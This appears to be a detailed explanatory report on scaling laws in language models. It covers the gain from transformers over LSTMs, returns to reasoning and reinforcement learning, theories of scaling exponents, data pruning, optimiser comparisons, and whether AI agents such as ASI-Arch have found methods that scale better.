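### How well the total holds up

Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the gains at the 2023 budget, for a total of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's split contributes 352 times, the correction of the split 3.7 times, and everything else about 2.6 times, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and the correction brings that to 88 percent. Better data, better tokenisers and many small inventions might account for the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and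 22,000.

The two conventions for measuring compute gains give very different results here. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. This is close to the published figure of 1,309 for the transformer and the corrected split combined. But an early transformer needs about 1/230 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

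The extrapolation is also very long. The biggest transformer runs, with 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, used about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the corrected split still made up most of the progress across that range.

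In models this small, the embedding table also takes up an unusually large share of the parameters. The tokeniser has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the smallest transformer in the fits represents each one with 32 numbers, so its embedding table holds 1.6 million parameters, nearly the whole model. In the largest transformer, the table is still about 44 percent of the model. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the mistake of Kaplan's group by measuring the operations in each run directly. But they worked at the small scales where that mistake arose, and a line fitted there could change slope at larger scales.

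The LSTM may have been poorly tuned, although the experimenters took some care. They tried a two-layer version, which did worse and had a smaller exponent, and they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, after finding that it worsened results. But developers have spent years learning to scale transformers, and little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Researchers long believed that transformers trained badly with SGD, a simple optimiser, until one group found settings that closed most of the gap with other optimisers. Similar settings might exist for the LSTM, and if they helped more at larger sizes, the difference in exponents would shrink.

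The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, however, which may have understated the advantage of transformers over recurrent networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that this advantage may grow with longer text. Every model was also trained on the same collection of web text, so the study can't show whether better data would have changed the exponent, as some theories of scaling suggest it could.

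Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, in models of speech. It therefore seems likely that the transformer improved the exponent. The factor of 352 is much less certain and might be ten times too high or too low.

### One discovery can look like steady progress

The move from LSTMs to transformers is a real counterpart to the earlier example with an invented exponent. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. The model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Its advantage over ordinary dense transformers, in which every token uses the whole network, stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly progress measured against them is zero.

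The 63 percent comes from the difference in scaling exponents. An LSTM improves more slowly with compute than a transformer does. To keep up with a transformer whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year, an LSTM's compute would have to grow between 6.5-fold and 7.1-fold a year, depending on whether one uses the early or the modern transformer's exponent. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows by 59 to 73 percent a year.

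A figure such as a doubling of efficiency every 8.4 months may therefore partly reflect a single discovery in 2017, the transformer, combined with growing budgets. In that case, efficiency would improve more slowly if budgets stopped growing. Forethought, using somewhat different figures for the same study, estimates that the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7 if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even at that slower rate, nearly all of the gain would have come from the transformer.

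However, the zero in this example depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant saving of 2 times. Forethought cites two papers that found larger savings, which keep growing with compute. One estimates a saving of 7 times at 10^22 operations, and the other 20 times at 10^20. If either is right, there has been measurable progress since the dense transformer, and mixture of experts is another scale-dependent gain. But the two estimates differ widely, with the larger saving at the smaller budget, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

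Other ways of measuring give different rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score on a capability index. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate in its title, compared with about 2.7× per year for a doubling every 8.4 months. The 60× figure averages across capability levels using the analyst's own weights. It measures how fast developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, so it does not show whether the curve at the frontier has become steeper.

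### Reasoning models

Most of these comparisons concern the loss after pre-training. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which brought a different kind of gain. OpenAI trained it on examples of worked reasoning and then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. People had been asking models to think step by step for some time, but this training improved the thinking itself, so o1 could make good use of a long chain of thought before answering.

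In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pre-training compute would match the gain from reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

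A tenfold gain is comparable to the earlier estimates for the transformer, but the comparison makes reasoning models look somewhat better than they are. For the Anthropic pair, about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from training and half from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI also found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on problems of that kind.

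A single multiplier also can't show whether the gain grows with pre-training compute. That would require comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models at several widely separated scales. Forethought thinks the gain likely does grow, partly because a model has to solve some problems by chance before RL has any successes to reinforce, but it acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence.

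Reasoning models count as a scaling breakthrough because they gave developers two new ways to increase capability, by using more compute for reinforcement learning and by using more compute to answer questions. Their long-run importance depends on how much capability each further multiplication of that compute adds.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of this, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solves, which can't exceed 100 percent, and found that a saturating curve fitted better than a power law:

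P(C) = P0 + (Pmax - P0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^b)

P0 is the pass rate before RL, and Pmax is the ceiling the run approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. If b were 1, a run would have made 91 percent of its possible gain at ten times Cmid and 99 percent at a hundred times. Beyond that, more compute would barely raise the same model's pass rate on the same problems.

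In pre-training, the floor E depends on the text, so no method should be able to lower it. In RL, Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling, while many other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that were ahead at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Their best recipe combined techniques others had already published, and they could predict its results at 100,000 hours from the first 50,000.

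A prediction over a factor of two is modest compared with the trends that Kaplan's group followed across more than six orders of magnitude. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They compared the saturating curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, the pattern Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. The two were often nearly indistinguishable within the range used for fitting. When they continued training to almost twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tasks were less reliable than those for mathematics. Researchers don't currently agree on the shape of the RL curve, so a claim that some method has improved its exponent would be hard to check.

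The exponent also depends on what the model is learning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used artificial logic puzzles that let the experimenters set the length of the proof and the richness of the logic separately. The compute needed for training grew as a power of the proof's length, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the proof's length took about twice the compute with the simplest logic and about six times with the richest. Models trained on the richer puzzles improved more on real reasoning tasks, despite the higher exponent.

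Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, is pessimistic about the returns to RL. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates from OpenAI's published results that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute for answering typically takes 10,000 times more compute for RL. He argues that developers could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. From that level, RL can grow about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pre-training did, and each further multiple is a major expense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind Ord's ratio are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Falling costs may make further RL scaling affordable, but they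 don't increase the improvement from each multiple of RL compute.

How well RL works also depends on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pre-training strongly predicts its performance after RL, and that the prediction gets cleaner as the amount of RL increases. A developer therefore can't simply abandon pre-training for RL.

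One possible explanation is that RL mostly teaches a model to choose better among approaches it already has. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question before and after RL, and found that the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the 16 earlier samples, though some of those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample. On several mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems than the original on the first attempt, but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. The gain from RL is real in both cases, but it would probably run out sooner where RL sharpens existing abilities.

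### Who made the discoveries

People found every one of these changes. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, Hoffmann's group at DeepMind corrected how compute should be split between model size and data, and OpenAI's researchers developed the training behind o1. Reasoning models come closest to an exception, because they learn from attempts they generate themselves during reinforcement learning. But people chose that method, picked the problems and defined success. Past scaling breakthroughs are therefore evidence that such methods exist, but they don't show whether an AI system could find one.

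## Could a method with a better exponent exist?

Nobody has proved that the transformer has the best possible scaling exponent, but no theory yet shows how to get a better one. In the leading theories, the exponent comes from the structure of the data. If the data alone determined it, a new architecture could bring only a constant-factor gain. But each theory also relies on an assumption about how the model learns, which might not hold for a new method.

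Most of these theories describe how loss falls with parameters or data, not with compute. If α and β are the exponents for parameters and data, and compute is split optimally between the two, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β). Because α and β are nearly equal for language models, doubling just one of them would raise the compute exponent by about a third.

### The dimension of the data

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) explain the exponent with geometry. They suppose that a trained network reduces the huge number of raw values in an image or a passage of text to a much smaller number, d, of features that matter for the task. Each input is then a point on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold. The network divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

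If each region has side s, covering the surface takes about s^(-d) regions. The number of regions a network can handle grows in proportion to its parameters, N, so s shrinks as N^(-1/d). A network built from straight-line pieces misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that miss, s⁴. Substituting for s gives

L(N) - E ∝ N^(-4/d)

The exponent α is therefore about 4/d. It is small for complicated data because halving the side length of each region takes 2^d times as many parameters.

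The formula worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, but it fit language less well. GPT-type models have a parameter exponent of about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but the dimension measured in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since loss can fall faster when the task has a simple structure. The GPT-2 result is consistent with that limit, but the theory doesn't predict the exponent for language. Their measurements of dimension also become less reliable above about 20, and are usually too low.

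In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same idea to training data. With D examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(-1/d), so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to d. They found a second regime in which the exponent is 1 whatever the architecture. This faster rate doesn't provide a way to avoid the slower one, because the loss is only approaching a limit set by whichever resource stays fixed. If the model stays fixed while the data grows, for example, the limit is the lowest loss a model of that size can reach.

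In the image experiments, adding noise to the pictures changed the exponent a lot, while merging the 100 categories into broader ones had no visible effect. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task. As another example of how much it varies with the data, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 in chemistry. That implies about seven dimensions if the factor of 4 applies, but this dimension is calculated from the exponent, so it isn't an independent test of the theory.

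The theory leaves some room for better methods, because the manifold may depend on the network that learns it. If a new architecture could represent the same text in 40 dimensions instead of 53, the exponent would rise from 0.076 to 0.1, and halving the reducible loss would take about 1,000 times as many parameters instead of about 10,000. Sharma and Kaplan expected architectures to differ little in this respect, partly because Kaplan's group had found that LSTMs and transformers scaled alike. Gundlach's group later measured a steeper curve for transformers, which weakens that argument. Bahri and colleagues found that networks that learn their own features scale noticeably better than networks with random, fixed features, and suggested using the exponent as a target for automated architecture search.

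### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from skills instead of geometry. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills, called quanta, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. It also assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the k-th most frequently needed skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(-(α+1)).

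Once a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the rest, which falls as n^(-α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the parameter exponent is α. Suppose also that a model needs τ examples to learn each skill. The n-th skill appears in about D·n^(-(α+1)) of the D training examples, so the model can learn roughly (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

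Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, as their model predicts. They also measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models, using the six smaller sizes and leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. Under their model, that exponent would imply that the frequencies of skills fall with a slope of -1.08. When they grouped a small language model's predictions into apparent skills, they got a slope of -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, so the agreement is weak evidence.

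The assumptions are also open to question. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may be gradual and that some skills may depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts of the order in which models learn skills, including some in which one skill requires another.

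According to the quantization model, a method that learned every skill from half as many examples would halve the data needed at every scale, which is a constant-factor gain. Fitting each skill into fewer parameters would also give a constant-factor gain. To improve the exponent, a method would have to save more on rare skills than on common ones. As an invented example, suppose skills are ranked from most to least common, and a skill 100 times further down the ranking needs only a tenth as many examples, perhaps because the model can assemble it from skills it already has. With α at 0.083, the data exponent would rise from 0.077 to 0.142.

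More passes over the same text would not produce a better exponent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to repeated data and notes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. A larger model then gains little if the text has too few examples of the skills it has yet to learn.

### An exponent from the statistics of language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) go further and predict the data exponent from properties of text. Their theory concerns how far back the text still helps a model predict the next token.

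To use a token m places back, the model first has to detect that tokens at that distance are related at all. The correlation fades as m^(-c), while the random noise in a sample of D tokens is about D^(-1/2). The greatest usable distance is where the two are equal, so it grows as D^(1/(2c)). A longer context also leaves less uncertainty about the next token, and the part of that uncertainty which more context can remove shrinks as m^(-h). Putting the two together gives

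L(D) - E ∝ D^(-h/(2c))

(The paper writes γ for h and β for c, but β already stands for the data exponent here.)

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, h is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the reducible loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch followed both predictions closely, though the Wikipedia prediction has a margin of error of ±0.025.

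This is a better test than the earlier theories passed for language, because nobody adjusted the prediction to fit the learning curve. The prediction still depends partly on trained models, since the researchers estimated h from their losses, but different architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The bigger limitation is that the tested models learned to use only a few tens of tokens of context, while the most advanced models have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The theory also covers only the case where training is limited by data rather than compute.

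The formula doesn't include the architecture, but it holds only if the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance it can see. Shallow networks probably fail this condition and have much worse exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures may meet it, and would then share one exponent and differ only in the coefficient. This could explain the history so far if the LSTM failed the condition and the transformer met it. The next architecture could then improve only the coefficient.

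In artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detector at every position, can do better than the theory's apparent limit. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to natural language, but they raise the possibility of an undiscovered class of architectures and learning algorithms with larger exponents.

### Beating the power law by choosing data

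A developer can also change the data. As a model improves, it learns less from a random training example, because most examples repeat what it has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues worked out what happens if the developer discards the redundant examples, a practice called data pruning.

Their theory covers the perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random points, and another, the student, tries to recover the teacher's boundary. When the student trains on random examples, its error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The points nearest the boundary are the hardest to classify and the most informative. If the student trains only on the hardest points, and these make up a fixed fraction of the data, its error falls exponentially at first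 but then returns to the old power law. If the fraction discarded instead grows with the pool of data, the error keeps falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, and each of those examples still adds a fixed amount of information.

Data pruning is the clearest theoretical case of something better than a power law, but it depends on a nearly perfect ranking of the examples. The ideal ranking uses the teacher's true boundary, which is what the student is trying to learn. If the ranking uses a boundary that is 10 degrees off, then with abundant data, keeping less than 24 percent of it brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. Once pruning reaches the limit, scaling follows a power law again.

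The pool must also grow faster than the set of examples kept. The exponential law counts only the kept examples, but someone has to collect and rank the others too. With a small pool, keeping the hardest examples makes the student worse because it hasn't yet learned the basics.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. On three standard image datasets, error fell faster than a power law when they started with more data and pruned more heavily. However, most ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet, the largest of the three, and the best let them discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.25. Models also often did better when they trained on the pruned set for as many steps as on the full one, and the extra steps use up some of the compute that pruning saves. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*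 (2023) argues that pruning methods that score each example generally fail once 30 percent or less of the data remains, so they can't beat the power law.

Sorscher and colleagues tested pruning only on image models, so their results don't establish that it would change the exponent for language, though they proposed large text collections as a promising next step. The quantization model suggests that the benefit would be small. If a training set were perfectly chosen, with exactly τ examples of each skill, starting with the most common, the number of skills learned would grow in direct proportion to the data, but the data exponent would rise only from 0.077 to 0.083. In that model, the remaining loss is spread over so many rare skills that no small set of examples can cover them.

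### How much recent progress came from data

Better text has helped language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

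Multiplying these gives 44, but the combined improvement was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Measuring gains separately overstated the total, as it did when Gundlach's group tested components of the transformer. The comparison also starts with the GPT-2 recipe, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the one architecture change that probably improved the exponent.

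Beren Millidge (2025) had made the same claim a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and proposed a similar experiment. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks this is mainly because its training data more closely resembles the tasks people test. He admitted that his evidence was "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because the term covers better data as well as better algorithms.

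The factor of 12 and the factor of at most 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for better data could both be right. Gundlach and colleagues were explaining progress in loss, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which can rise a lot when the training text resembles the questions.

Neither figure shows a better exponent. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for larger models, which can absorb poor text along with good, and heavy filtering would require training those models on the same material many times. If so, the gain from filtering would shrink with scale, whereas Sorscher and colleagues expected pruning to bring larger gains on larger collections. Most of the text collections were also selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve that selection only so far. Expert-written and synthetic text might extend the supply, but the experiment didn't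 test either.

### What human learning shows

Human learning is often cited as proof that better methods are possible. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years, though 100 million is a more realistic figure. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is at least 1,000 times as many as a person hears and probably nearer 10,000 times.

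The human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained language model, which weakens the objection that evolution did most of the training before birth. Its 3 billion letters carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Reading and driving are also too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. The genome must mostly describe how to build a learner, which is the kind of thing AI researchers are looking for. But a short description can still be very hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years. The objection is therefore more a reason to think a better method would be hard to discover than a reason to think none exists.

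It is fairer to compare a student with a pre-trained language model, because both have already learned a great deal. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes models as still highly data-inefficient when acquiring new knowledge from a small, specialised collection of text. A student can learn a subject from a few textbooks. A model can use a textbook included in its prompt, but it needs far more text to build the same knowledge into its parameters. Prior training alone therefore doesn't seem to close the gap in data efficiency between models and people.

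A different objection is that counting words leaves out most of what a child experiences. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and they get answers when they ask questions. Sight can't be essential, since children born blind still become fluent speakers, but blind children can also act and get a response. Being able to ask about whatever is still unclear may be a large part of children's advantage. It resembles very effective data pruning in which the learner chooses the next example.

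People and language models also learn to do different things. A model is penalized when it fails to predict the next word of a patent or an obscure football report, but a person can speak well while ignoring both. Conversing as well as a model therefore doesn't show that a person would match its loss, L. If the quantization model is right, a language model's remaining loss comes from a long list of rare skills, most of which people never learn.

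Even if people do learn from much less data than models, they may not use less compute. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but suppose it performs 10^15 operations a second, a common middle guess. Over 20 years, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, close to what Chinchilla's training took. People may do far more computation for each word they hear than models do for each word of training text. A method that copied this would help developers who are running out of text, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the compute exponent.

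As with learning to drive, the size of the gap between people and models doesn't determine the data exponent. If a person learns as much from 100 million words as a model does from a trillion, people could have the same exponent as models but need 10,000 times less data at every level of performance. Their exponent could equally be 1.5 times as large, if the two learning curves met after a single word.

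### What is possible, and what nobody has ruled out

Experiments have shown that the exponent depends on whether a network learns its own features, and probably on whether it is an LSTM or a transformer. When training images are well chosen, error can fall faster than a power law, at least over the range tested. People learn to use language well from a tiny fraction of the text that models need, which shows that a physical system can do so.

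None of this amounts to a method whose compute advantage over the transformer keeps growing on general text. Such a method could still exist because the theories that tie the exponent to the data have been tested only on small models, and each relies on an assumption that might not hold for a new method. If the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also holds for the largest models, a method could improve the data exponent only by learning long-range structure in language before the correlations between pairs of tokens are strong enough to reveal it. Transformers trained on natural text have shown no sign of doing this, but results from convolutional networks trained on artificial languages suggest that it is possible in principle.

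## Has any AI system found a method that scales better?

No published result yet shows an AI system finding a method that scales better than a well-tuned alternative. Agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own, have found better architectures and faster ways to train small models. But most of these gains come from tests at one or two model sizes, too few to tell whether the gains grow with compute. The closest claim is in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that agents designed an architecture that scales 54 percent faster than Meta's Llama 3.2. AI companies may have stronger unpublished results.

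To count as direct evidence for the forecasts, a result has to meet four conditions:

- An AI system found the method.
- Researchers compared the method with a well-tuned baseline at several scales.
- The method's advantage grew with scale.
- Another group reproduced the result.

Researchers have to measure a new method's advantage in compute, because the gap in loss can mislead. A method that reduces the compute needed by a constant factor removes the same percentage of the reducible loss at every scale, so the gap shrinks as the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.093, a method that needs a tenth of the compute removes 19 percent of the reducible loss. That is a gap of 0.35 when the old method has a reducible loss of 1.8, but only 0.15 when it has 0.8. Anyone who compared only the losses would think the new method's advantage was shrinking, even though it still needed a tenth of the compute.

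### Why one model size is not enough

The best illustration comes from optimisers that people designed. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and many papers claim that an alternative trains models up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, and a few of the best on models with 1.2 billion. At each size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as the amount of training text grew, and used it to calculate how much text AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. The speed-up is that amount divided by the amount the other optimiser used.

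Many of the claimed speed-ups came from weak baselines. Several papers trained AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe, but tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion. When Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

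Even that advantage shrank as models grew. The best speed-up was about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, 1.3 times at the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have expected a saving of nearly 30 percent at every scale. (The speed-up can't be literally inversely proportional to model scale, though it is described in the abstract as such. The largest model was nine times the size of the smallest, so a speed-up of 1.4 would have become a large slowdown.) At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimisers no longer improved benchmark results. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the best of them, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

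For Muon and two similar optimisers, the speed-up fell with model size but rose with the amount of text used to train a model of a given size. The same experiments could therefore support a claim that the advantage grows with scale or that it shrinks.

Muon's decline may be partly due to poor tuning. Wen and colleagues tuned the smaller models directly, but for the largest they predicted the best settings from a formula, which they checked against a full search only for AdamW. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites work in which Muon kept a 40 percent gain in compute efficiency across scales once its settings were adjusted correctly for each size. That would be a useful constant-factor gain. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real advantage at large scale, as well as create a false one at small scale.

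*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes comparing optimisers by fitting the exponents once, usually on AdamW, and then fitting only the scaling factors for each of the others. This makes the comparison less sensitive to noise in small runs than fitting a separate law to each optimiser. But the method assumes that all optimisers share the same exponents, so researchers looking for a better exponent would still need separate fits over a wide range of compute.

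### Primer and Lion

Automated searches for better methods predate today's agents. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer. The search began with copies of the transformer's program, changed them at random and kept the variants that reached the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. It had to start from a working design because 78 percent of random programs of the same length couldn't train for more than five minutes. After about 25,000 candidates, it produced an architecture called Primer. Most of Primer's gain comes from squaring the output of the activation function and mixing each token's internal representation with those of the two tokens before it.

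So and colleagues claim that Primer's savings "increase as compute scale grows" and follow a power law. These savings reflect a constant-factor gain, not a better exponent. The researchers trained models with 23 million to 385 million parameters and compared the best model size for each compute budget. On a logarithmic plot, the lines for Primer and the transformer were roughly parallel, as they are for any constant-factor gain. If Primer divides the transformer's compute C by a constant factor b, it saves C(1 - 1/b) operations, so the savings grow in proportion to C.

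The factor b grows if the model size stays fixed, because a model of a given size learns less and less from further training. A slightly worse design can then need far more compute to reach the same loss. At 537 million parameters, Primer matched Google's original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less compute. Against a strengthened transformer, it saved a factor of only 1.2 at that same loss, but a factor of 2 at the lower loss that the strengthened transformer reached after a full-length run. A developer could avoid much of this extra compute by training a larger model instead. Training the baseline for too long could exaggerate the saving, as So and colleagues acknowledge, and they copied a published training setup to avoid this.

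They used default settings for all the designs, so a better-tuned transformer might have narrowed the gap. One of the search's discoveries, a much wider inner layer, helped a lot at about 35 million parameters but less in larger models, and they left it out of the recommended design. The search had trained every candidate at roughly the smaller size, so its results could not show that the benefit would fade.

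*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) used program search to find an optimiser called Lion. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (which indicates how to adjust the parameter) and one of its square. Lion keeps only the first, which saves memory, and uses only its sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that an optimiser found on small models or substitute tasks may not work as well in full-scale training.

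Lion is still useful for saving memory, but independent researchers have since found that it doesn't scale better than AdamW. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it was at most 5 percent slower than AdamW, but the gap widened as models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Lion and similar optimisers could beat AdamW on smaller models when each update used a large batch of text, but that this advantage was gone at 720 million parameters.

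### Agents that design architectures

Earlier searches changed programs at random, but newer systems use language models to propose and explain each change. One of the best known is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Its language models propose an architecture, write the code, train the model and analyse the results before proposing the next one. ASI-Arch searched among linear attention designs, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square.

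The AI system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the linear-attention design that Xu and colleagues used as their baseline. They then tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art under their own test conditions. Of the five they trained at 1.3 billion parameters, the best averaged 52.01 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 percent for DeltaNet. That 0.97-point gain is nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a design by human researchers.

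A ratio of benchmark gains isn't a compute saving, though, and the average is also noisy. Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points lower than the original in the same comparison, although it predicts text slightly better. Two of the 14 benchmarks more than account for the drop. The loss is better evidence that ASI-Arch found a real improvement. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best design had a perplexity of 15.77, against 17.00 for DeltaNet. (Perplexity is another way to express loss: a perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.)

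The experiments covered three model sizes but weren't designed to measure a scaling exponent. The 20-million-parameter and 340-million-parameter models trained on 1 billion tokens each, and the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 15 billion. The number of tokens per parameter therefore fell from about 50 to 3, then rose to 12. The main results show that the chosen designs still beat DeltaNet at a larger size, but they don't give the compute saving at each size.

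ASI-Arch would also probably have rejected some designs with better exponents, because a design had to beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters to advance. The final runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as the first runs. If a design like the hypothetical one above, with an exponent of 0.12, overtook the baseline only at the scale of the final runs, it would have been well behind at the first stage, and ASI-Arch would have discarded it.

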